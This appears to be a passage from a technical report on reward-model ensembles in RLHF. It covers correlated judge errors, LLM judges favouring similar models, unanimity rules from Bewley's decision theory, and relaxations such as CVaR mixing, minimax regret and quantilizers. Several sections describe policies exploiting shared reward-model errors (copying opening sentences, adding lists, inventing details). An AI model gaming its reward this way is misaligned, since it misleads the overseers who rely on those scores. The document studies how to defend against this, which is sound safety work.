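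When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they shared a developer or architecture, but these factors explained only part of the agreement. On the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when from different developers. Kim and colleagues measured agreement only on questions that both models got wrong, so these percentages don't show how often two models fail together.

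Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement between models in a way that adjusts for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Their measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for models that agree no more than independent models would, and 1 for models that always agree.

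Nine language-model judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model got 41% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right and the Llama model got 51%. A reward model that shares a policy's misconceptions would fail to penalize them, and so would an ensemble whose members all share them.

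Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Their analysis covered more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's article *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own*. Replacing every member of an ensemble with a stronger model may therefore reduce the total error while increasing the fraction of it that the members share.

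Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were worth

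9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. On a benchmark for reward models, where judges choose the better of two answers, the figure was 1.99.

A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94% of the sentence pairs. The actual panel was right on 72.0%, about the same as its best single judge. Across four data sets, the best stable method among more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even though some methods used the correct labels to set the judges' weights. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

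All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them, while the majority vote was wrong on 28% of all pairs. Requiring every judge to agree therefore rejects many errors, but if the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous labels would have been wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why an outvoted model can be valuable. Models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Requiring improvement under every reward model lets a single correct model block a policy that the others wrongly score above the baseline. But a model that is wrong can also block a policy, and we can't tell from the scores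 alone whether the model blocking it is right.

These studies used fixed questions, whereas training against an ensemble pushes the policy toward answers that the members overrate. Kohli also cautions that the degree of correlation may differ for open-ended answers.

### An audit of four judges

Afrin and Shihab measured correlated errors on answers that reward models had selected. In one audit, four reward models from three families judged answers from two small language models, and the panel was worth about 1.5 independent judges. Going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. The gap in quality between the selected answer and the best of the 32 available fell by only 10% and 16%.

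The figure of 1.5 may be too low because the audit used another learned reward model, from the Llama family, to measure true quality. If that model's score is r\* + η, then every judge's measured error includes the same −η, which makes their errors look correlated even if they are not. Suppose four judges' errors and η are all independent with variance 1. Any two measured errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the judges appear to be worth 1.6 votes instead of four.

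A second audit avoided this problem by using school arithmetic questions with known answers. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each question, and six rules were each used to select one answer. On 120 test questions, the mean picked a correct answer 12 times, the minimum and the variance penalty 13 times each, and the best single reward model 9 times. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean, although ensembles of five did slightly better on average than single reward models.

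This result is weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter. The language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, and for about 76 of the 120 questions none of its 32 answers was correct. The difference between the minimum and the mean was one question, which is too small to show which is better, and the audit covered only one task.

### Making the members differ

Pretraining the reward models separately is the remedy with the clearest experimental support. In Eisenstein and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries, an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining had a win rate of 90.0%, compared with 87.3% for one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Gleave and Irving had already suggested this remedy. But pretraining several large models is expensive, and policies could still exploit the ensemble through lists and length.

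Giving each member a different sample of the same comparisons seems to help less. In Gleave and Irving's experiments, resampling produced no statistically significant improvement in how well disagreement predicted error. Resampling also can't remove a bias that most annotators share. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences. Its researchers blamed annotators under time pressure, who had treated copying as a sign of accuracy. Any random sample of those comparisons would have contained the same bias. Comparisons from annotators who had time to check the facts would be more useful.

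Choosing judges from different model families takes little extra work when the judges already exist, but the benefit is uncertain. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.39 for judges from different families, only about 0.05 lower than for judges from the same one. The most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini at 0.60, came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of independent votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Using different families can still help catch particular errors. In the earlier experiment, the Qwen reward model rewarded invented details and the Llama one did not. Developers would do better to measure the correlation on answers from their own policy than to assume that models from different families err independently. If they could halve the average correlation in Kohli's panel to 0.2, nine judges would be worth about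 3.5 independent votes.

Developers could also deliberately train members to disagree. They would collect unlabelled answers from the current policy and train the members to score them as differently as possible while still fitting the annotators' comparisons. If lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, one member might learn to add points for a list and another to subtract them. The requirement would then block a policy whose only change was to write more lists.

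This approach would turn some shared extrapolation errors into visible disagreement. It could not correct an error learned from the comparisons, because every member would still have to fit them. Members trained to oppose each other on every feature that the data leave undetermined would also block good changes along with bad ones. Pushing the members' weights apart, as one LoRA ensemble described earlier does, is a less direct way to make them disagree.

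### Checks from outside the ensemble

Comparing the reward models' scores can't reveal an error they all share, so developers need other evidence of quality. For arithmetic or code, a program can check the answers, but this helps only if the policy sometimes succeeds. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the language model solved none of the programming problems, so the check could not distinguish better answers from worse ones. A program that checks only the final answer also misses errors in the explanation.

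For open-ended answers, people can compare the new policy's answers with the reference policy's. With 1,000 prompts and one comparison for each, the standard error of the new policy's win rate is about 1.6 points. If its true win rate were 45%, this test would usually show that it was worse than the reference, even if it had scored higher than the reference under every reward model. The evaluators need enough time and expertise to avoid the mistakes in the original comparisons. A language model can do some of the judging, but Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that limits the savings when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. No method of correcting the judge's bias can then reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

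Outside checks have errors too, but Afrin and Shihab show how using two checks can correct for this. Suppose the first check measures r\* + η₁ and the second measures r\* + η₂. If developers measure one member's error against the first check and another member's against the second, the results contain −η₁ and −η₂. When η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of the members' errors, they add nothing on average to the covariance between the two results, so developers can use it to estimate how much error the members share. A program and a human evaluator are more likely to meet this condition than two language models.

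The method needs a lot of data. On the arithmetic task, Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers and two checks, exact answers and a held-out reward model. The typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. Every bound was therefore as large as the scoring scale allowed and guaranteed nothing. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

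When human labels are limited, developers shouldn't use them all on answers the reward models disagree about. Those labels can correct individual models' errors, but shared errors occur among answers the models agree on. A random sample of the new policy's highest-scoring answers would cover these too. Developers can also look for sudden changes in style, as Eisenstein and colleagues did when they compared the length, copying and share of lists in the policy's answers with those in the preference data. This comparison needs no measure of true reward and can help evaluators find the answers most worth checking, though a change in style may be an improvement.

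## How much improvement the requirement gives up

Requiring improvement under every reward model will block some changes that would have helped users, even when the models in the ensemble make different errors. The more independent the errors, the more likely it is that at least one model scores a good change too low. Designers who accept this drawback need a reason to keep the requirement instead of letting gains under some models outweigh losses under others.

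### The argument for unanimity

The argument has three premises:

1. The true reward is in the plausible set, or is a non-negative combination of rewards in it.
2. Designers have no trustworthy weights for how likely each reward is to be the true one.
3. A loss against the baseline matters more than a missed gain of the same size.

If the first premise holds, a policy that improves under every reward model in the set also improves under the true one. The second premise rules out averaging across the models, because the sign of the average can depend on the weights. For example, if a change gains 2 points under one model and loses 1 under another, its average gain is positive when the second model has less than two-thirds of the weight and negative when it has more. The first two premises allow designers to adopt or refuse such a change, and only the third gives them a reason to refuse it.

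The rule comes from economics. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, built on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley's decision maker considers a whole set Π of probability distributions and prefers option x to option y only if

E_p[x] > E_p[y] for every p in Π

He then adds an inertia assumption, which is that people keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative in this sense.

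Bewley's rule applies here if each reward model is a possible state of the world and the policy's gain under that model is the payoff. Each distribution in Π is then a set of weights on the reward models. The rule is ordinary averaging if Π contains a single distribution, and the strict version of the requirement if Π contains every weighting. Designers might instead trust the weights roughly, and use a Π between these extremes. For example, if the second model's weight could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the change that gains 2 points under one model and loses 1 under the other passes, because its average gain is at least 0.2.

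Bewley argues that inertia is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. Someone who moves to an option that is better than the status quo under some distributions and worse under others is equally rational. The third premise therefore has to be justified by the stakes. Developers have usually watched the existing policy in use and know many of its failures, whereas training may have just taught the new policy to exploit errors nobody has seen. This is a good reason for caution about a widely used system, but a weak one if the baseline is untested.

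### Max-min and multi-utility theory

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory also starts from a set of probability distributions, but it ranks options by their lowest expected value. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) compares the two theories. Bewley drops completeness, the assumption that a decision maker can rank any two options. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep it but weaken independence, the assumption that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

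Without independence, the choice between two policies can depend on how other prompts are handled. Suppose policy A scores 4 under each of two reward models, while policy B scores 10 and 0. Max-min chooses A, whose lowest score is 4. Now let A or B handle only half the prompts, while policy C, which scores 0 and 10, handles the rest. With A, the averages are 2 and 7. With B, they are 5 and 5, so max-min now chooses B. One team's change to programming answers could therefore reverse another team's choice of policy for medical answers. The requirement rejects replacing A with B in both cases, because the replacement gains 6 points under one model and loses 4 under the other when made on all prompts, and gains 3 and loses 2 when made on half of them.

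Max-min also favors even outcomes. Bewley notes that people who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory would be very likely to buy insurance, because evening out their outcomes raises the worst case. The decision makers in Bewley's own theory might refuse both to buy insurance and to sell it. The same preference is why max-min allowed a four-point loss in the earlier two-model example.

In Bewley's theory, people know what each outcome is worth but not how likely it is. Reward models present the reverse problem, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, addressed. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for a finite number of outcomes. Take a preference relation over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It satisfies reflexivity, transitivity,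 independence and continuity exactly when there is a convex set U of utility functions such that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q if and only if

Σ_y p(y)·u(y) ≥ Σ_y q(y)·u(y) for every u in U

For a single prompt, a policy is a lottery over answers, so this is the expected-reward requirement with U as the plausible set. Any ranking that obeys these axioms, even one that leaves some pairs of policies unranked, is therefore the requirement for some set of rewards. The theorem doesn't specify which rewards belong in the set. It also doesn't favour a baseline, so keeping the existing policy in unranked cases still depends on inertia.

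### Objections and replies

A Bayesian would reject the second premise, because designers always know something about their reward models, such as how well each predicts held-out comparisons, and can turn that knowledge into weights. A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports this objection. In Danan and colleagues' restatement, several individuals and society as a whole all rank lotteries by expected utility. Society's ranking then respects every unanimous preference exactly when its utility function is a non-negative weighted sum of the individuals' functions, plus a constant. If the individuals are reward models, designers who want to rank every pair of policies by expected utility and never contradict a ranking that all the models share must weight the models, at least implicitly.

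Bewley answers that rationality doesn't require people to rank every pair of options when they don't know the probabilities. Critics usually reply that incomplete rankings leave people open to exploitation through a series of trades, known as a money pump. Suppose policy X scores 10 and 1 under two reward models, Y scores 6 and 5, and Z scores 9.9 and 0.9. Designers who treat unranked policies as interchangeable might replace X with Y and then Y with Z, ending up 0.1 lower under both models than where they started. Inertia prevents this because neither replacement scores higher than its predecessor under both models.

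This shows that designers can reasonably do without weights, but not that they should ignore good ones. Accuracy on old comparisons is a poor basis for weights, because reward models that predict those comparisons equally well can differ greatly on a new policy's answers. If human evaluators have checked a sample of the new answers, designers have a better basis, and requiring unanimity discards some of that information. The disagreement with the Bayesian is also narrower than it looks, because it concerns when to leave the baseline. By the existence theorem, a policy that no other policy strictly improves on under every plausible reward model is optimal for some weighting, so a Bayesian with those weights could also have chosen it.

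Another objection is that a single poor reward model can block any policy. If one model in the set gives its highest scores to answers that begin with the baseline's habitual opening phrase, it may block every policy that drops the phrase. To address this, developers can ask people to compare the baseline's answers with those of the policies a model has blocked, and retrain or remove the model if people often prefer the blocked policies' answers. Developers should set the standard for removal in advance, or they may be tempted to discard any model that blocks a launch.

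Accepting updates by a large majority instead of unanimously removes the protection over a series of updates. Suppose developers accept any update that improves the policy under four of five reward models. Five updates in a row could each gain 1 point under four reward models and lose 5 under the remaining one, with a different reward model losing each time. All five updates would pass, but the final policy would be 1 point worse under every reward model. Unanimity prevents this because each update must improve the policy under every reward model, so the gains add up.

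The requirement also favours the baseline simply because it came first. Two companies with identical reward models but different baselines could each refuse to adopt the other's policy. Bewley accepts the equivalent result for individuals, who may have the same preferences but settle on different options and then not want to switch. Favouring the baseline is harder to defend when the existing policy is harming people, because keeping it prolongs the harm.

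A baseline that is bad under every plausible reward model causes little trouble, since many policies will improve on it. Syed and Schapire's method, for instance, didn't copy the driver who tried to hit cars. A baseline causes more trouble when people know it is bad but some plausible reward model scores it highly. Designers can then choose a different baseline, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the baseline being the current policy. They could use an earlier version, or one that declines risky requests, as long as they would be willing to deploy it if no better policy met the requirement.

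The last objection is that the process can stop when no single step improves the policy under every reward model, even though several steps together would. One update might gain 3 points under model 1 and lose 1 under model 2, and a second might do the reverse. Neither update meets the requirement alone, but applying both would gain 2 points under each model.

In an example from Bewley, someone will earn 3 units of income in a bad year or 5 in a good one, and believes the probability of a bad year is between 1/6 and 1/3. They borrow 2 units now without considering that insurance might become available. When it does, they refuse it, because buying it would lower their expected utility if the probability of a bad year were 1/6. Yet a plan to borrow slightly more and buy a little insurance if it became available would have raised their expected utility at every probability in the range. Bewley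 proves that inertia needn't lead to an inferior plan if successive choices are independent, and says some assumption of this kind seems necessary. Updates to one neural network are not independent, since they change the same weights.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by training for many steps, allowing temporary losses, and comparing only the resulting policy with the baseline. The guarantee concerns only the first and last policies, so skipping the intermediate tests doesn't weaken it as long as developers don't deploy the versions in between.

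### How often good and bad changes pass

A simple model shows how much improvement unanimity gives up. Suppose a change has a true gain of g, and each member's measured gain is g plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. This error comes from the reward model itself, so sampling more answers doesn't reduce it. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the change passes under all K members with probability

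Φ(g/s)ᴷ

A change that is truly better by one standard deviation (g = s) passes under a single member 84% of the time. It passes under all 5 members of a set of 5 42% of the time, and under all 10 of a set of 10 only 18%. A change that is worse by the same amount passes under all 5 about 0.01% of the time.

These figures change considerably when members share some of their error. The table gives the results for five members, with each member's total error held constant.

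| Share of error variance common to all members | Better change passes | Worse change passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0.01% |
| Half | 59% | 1.5% |
| All | 84% | 16% |

Errors shared across the reward models let good changes pass more easily, but they weaken the protection much more. An ensemble that rarely blocks a change may therefore have members that are too similar.

The improvement a change needs to pass grows slowly as more reward models are added. To have a 90% chance of passing, a change must be truly better by 2.0 standard deviations with five reward models and by 2.3 with ten.

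Unanimity is an inefficient test when all members are equally reliable and their errors are independent. If developers instead required the mean gain of five members to exceed 0.66 standard deviations, they would accept the worse change just as rarely, but they would accept the better one 77% of the time instead of 42%. The advantage is much smaller when half the error variance is shared. With the margin adjusted so that both tests accept the worse change 1.5% of the time, the mean accepts the better change 66% of the time, compared with 59% for unanimity.

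The mean does worse than unanimity when only a minority of members is right. Suppose a change makes the policy one standard deviation worse, and one of the five members measures this correctly. The other four share an error that makes the change look like an improvement of 1.5 standard deviations. The mean gain is then one standard deviation, which exceeds the margin, so the mean rule accepts a change that unanimity would block.

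The same model can be used to quantify the third premise. Suppose better and worse changes of this size are equally common, and the alternative to unanimity is to accept any change with a positive mean gain. With independent errors, this mean rule misses 1.3% of the better changes and accepts 1.3% of the worse ones. Unanimity rejects nearly all of the worse changes but misses 58% of the better ones, so it is worthwhile only if a loss is at least 45 times as bad as a missed gain of the same size. With half the error variance shared, a factor of about 4 is enough, because the mean rule then accepts 10% of the worse changes. The factor also falls if training proposes more worse changes than better ones, as it might late in a run. If worse changes were nine times as common, the factor for independent errors would fall from 45 to 5.

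The 45-fold figure would be hard to justify for routine improvements to style, though it might be reasonable for changes that could make dangerous answers more common. Developers who find that unanimity gives up too much improvement can relax it in several ways, each of which weakens a different part of the guarantee.

### Allowing a small loss

The simplest relaxation accepts a policy if

G_r(π) ≥ −τ for every r in the plausible set

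With a tolerance of τ, the policy can be worse than the baseline, but by no more than τ if the true reward is in the set. In the five-member example with independent errors, a tolerance of half a standard deviation raises the better change's chance of passing from 42% to 71%, and the worse change's from 0.01% to 0.28%. Accepting any change that passes under at least four of the five members, with no tolerance, gives the better change an 82% chance and the worse change the same 0.28%, but it doesn't limit the loss under the fifth member.

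For the reasons given earlier, developers should first put the members on a common scale and measure every loss from the original baseline.

### Averaging over the worst rewards

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, balance average performance against the worst plausible rewards. Their method, PG-BROIL, extends the earlier approach by Brown, Niekum and Petrik to tasks with continuous movement and unknown dynamics. When it measures performance against a baseline, it maximizes

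λ·E_R[G_R(π)] + (1 − λ)·CVaR_α[G_R(π)]

Here R is a reward drawn from a probability distribution over the plausible rewards. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average gain over the worst 1 − α fraction of that distribution. With λ = 1 the method optimizes the average gain over the whole distribution, and with λ = 0 it optimizes only the CVaR.

In each round, the agent acts, and the algorithm scores its behaviour under every sampled reward. The next update gives extra weight to the rewards under which the agent does worst. This takes more computation than ordinary training but no additional experience.

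In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to collect rubbish and avoid a grey border from only three comparisons between demonstrations. Optimizing the mean of the plausible rewards led it to collect 1.6 pieces per episode, while PG-BROIL collected 8.4 and spent less time in the border. The mean reward gave the robot about as much credit for staying in the white area as for collecting rubbish. Some plausible rewards penalized time in the white area, so hedging against them made the robot collect more. Caution therefore improved performance here, although Javed and colleagues reported results for the value of λ that worked best, which makes the method look better. On a navigation task, λ = 0 did worse than λ = 0.2 on both average and worst-case reward. Javed and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable because rewards move abruptly in and out of the worst group.

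This method gives up protection under each individual reward. If the average gain over the worst 5% is non-negative, the probability of a loss is below 5% under the assumed distribution. That distribution could be wrong, and a loss could still be large. With λ above zero, gains elsewhere can offset a negative average in the worst 5%. The method also needs weights, which designers lack according to the second premise. With five equally weighted members, the average over the worst 5% is the lowest gain, so relaxing unanimity requires a fraction above 20%. At 40%, the test averages the two lowest gains.

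### Mixing the ordinary and worst-case rewards

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, apply a similar compromise to language models. Their objective is

λ·J_nominal(π) + (1 − λ)·minᵢ J_{rᵢ}(π)

with a KL penalty in both terms. The five reward models share one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and differ only in their output layers. Each layer gives a score and an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the nominal reward is the score from the layer with the lowest uncertainty. Yan and colleagues reject the pure worst case because it tends to produce mediocre results everywhere and depends heavily on how designers build the plausible set.

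Policies trained with six values of λ were tested on public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. After 200 training steps, average accuracy was 0.99% higher with λ = 0.4, and 1.40% higher with λ = 0.6, than with the nominal reward alone. After 800 steps, these advantages grew to 2.42% and 2.03%. On some benchmarks, continued training on the nominal reward alone reduced accuracy. Because the benchmarks have their own answer keys, they can reveal errors that all five layers share, but they are a poor measure of the quality of open-ended answers.

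Writing the same mixture in terms of gains shows what it surrenders. If a policy's mixed gain is non-negative, then

minᵢ G_{rᵢ}(π) ≥ −(λ / (1 − λ))·G_nominal(π)

With λ = 0.4, the loss under some plausible reward model can be up to two-thirds of the nominal gain, and with λ = 0.6, up to one and a half times the gain. Unlike a fixed tolerance, the permitted loss grows with the nominal gain, which is risky if the nominal reward is badly wrong.

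If the nominal reward is the mean of K members, the mixed test is equivalent to Bewley's rule with a limited set of weights. The policy must gain on average under every weighting that gives each member at least λ/K of the weight. With five members and λ = 0.4, that minimum is 8%. Designers can therefore set λ by deciding the least weight they could reasonably give any one member. Yan and colleagues' objective doesn't subtract a baseline, so it doesn't guarantee these gains.

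### Minimizing regret

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy for each reward model. It doesn't guarantee that the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline, but it limits the loss. If the policy's maximum regret is δ, it does at most δ worse than the baseline under any reward model in the set, because the best policy for that model is at least as good as the baseline. Designers can't choose δ in advance, as they can τ, because it depends on how strongly the reward models conflict.

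For language models, minimax regret also penalizes policies for failing to exploit errors in a learned reward, because the best policy under that reward is often one that exploits them. Comparing only policies within a fixed KL divergence of the baseline reduces this problem.

Regret may be more useful for deciding what to ask people. Regan and Boutilier simulated a user who could say whether the reward for an action in a given situation was above some value. The computer asked about the rewards that mattered most to the current minimax-regret policy or to the policy that beat it by the most. In random tasks with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about two-thirds of the original uncertainty remaining. In a task about allocating computer resources, it asked about only 12% of 900 rewards. Designers may likewise be able to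 leave most disagreements between reward models unresolved and ask people only about those that block a promising policy.

Sometimes reward models disagree because users want different things. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study tasks where designers prepare several policies and choose between them once they learn which model is correct. Across their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced worst-case regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero. If some users want brief answers and others want detailed ones, a developer could train two policies and let users choose. Each policy would then have to improve only under the reward models that describe its own users. This doesn't help if nobody ever learns which reward is correct. Lutz and colleagues also prove that finding the policies is NP-hard,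 even when there is only one, if policies must be deterministic and the models may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 to limit the damage from errors that designers haven't identified. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible answers by a learned reward, keeps the top answers that together make up a fraction q of the baseline's probability, and samples from them in their original proportions. With q = 0.1, it chooses at random from the highest-ranked tenth of what the baseline would have said.

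No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Therefore, for every cost c that is never negative,

E_π[c] ≤ E_π₀[c] / q

If the baseline gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000. The same tenfold limit applies to every non-negative cost, including one that no reward model detects, so it still holds when all the reward models share an error.

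The quantilizer surrenders the promise of improvement, since costs can rise up to tenfold in this example. To see when it still improves on the baseline, write the true reward as r − c, where c is the amount by which the learned reward r overrates an answer. Then

true gain ≥ G_r(π) − (1/q − 1)·E_π₀[c]

If the learned reward overrates the baseline's answers by 0.02 points on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 truly improves on the baseline whenever its gain under the learned reward exceeds 0.18 points. Human evaluators can estimate the average overrating from the baseline's answers, without predicting which answers training will produce. But they could easily miss a very large error that occurs very rarely.

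Developers can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by drawing 100 answers from the baseline and picking one at random from the top ten. No answer's probability can then rise more than tenfold, whereas returning the best of the 100 could raise an answer's probability up to a hundredfold. These limits multiply across messages, so if the system quantilizes each of ten messages separately, the limit for the whole conversation is a factor of ten billion.

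A quantilizer can also use an ensemble of reward models. Developers could rank the baseline's answers by their smallest gain across the members, sample from the top tenth, and test whether the resulting policy meets the requirement. A policy that passes improves on the baseline under every member, and an error shared by all of them can raise any harm to at most ten times its level under the baseline.
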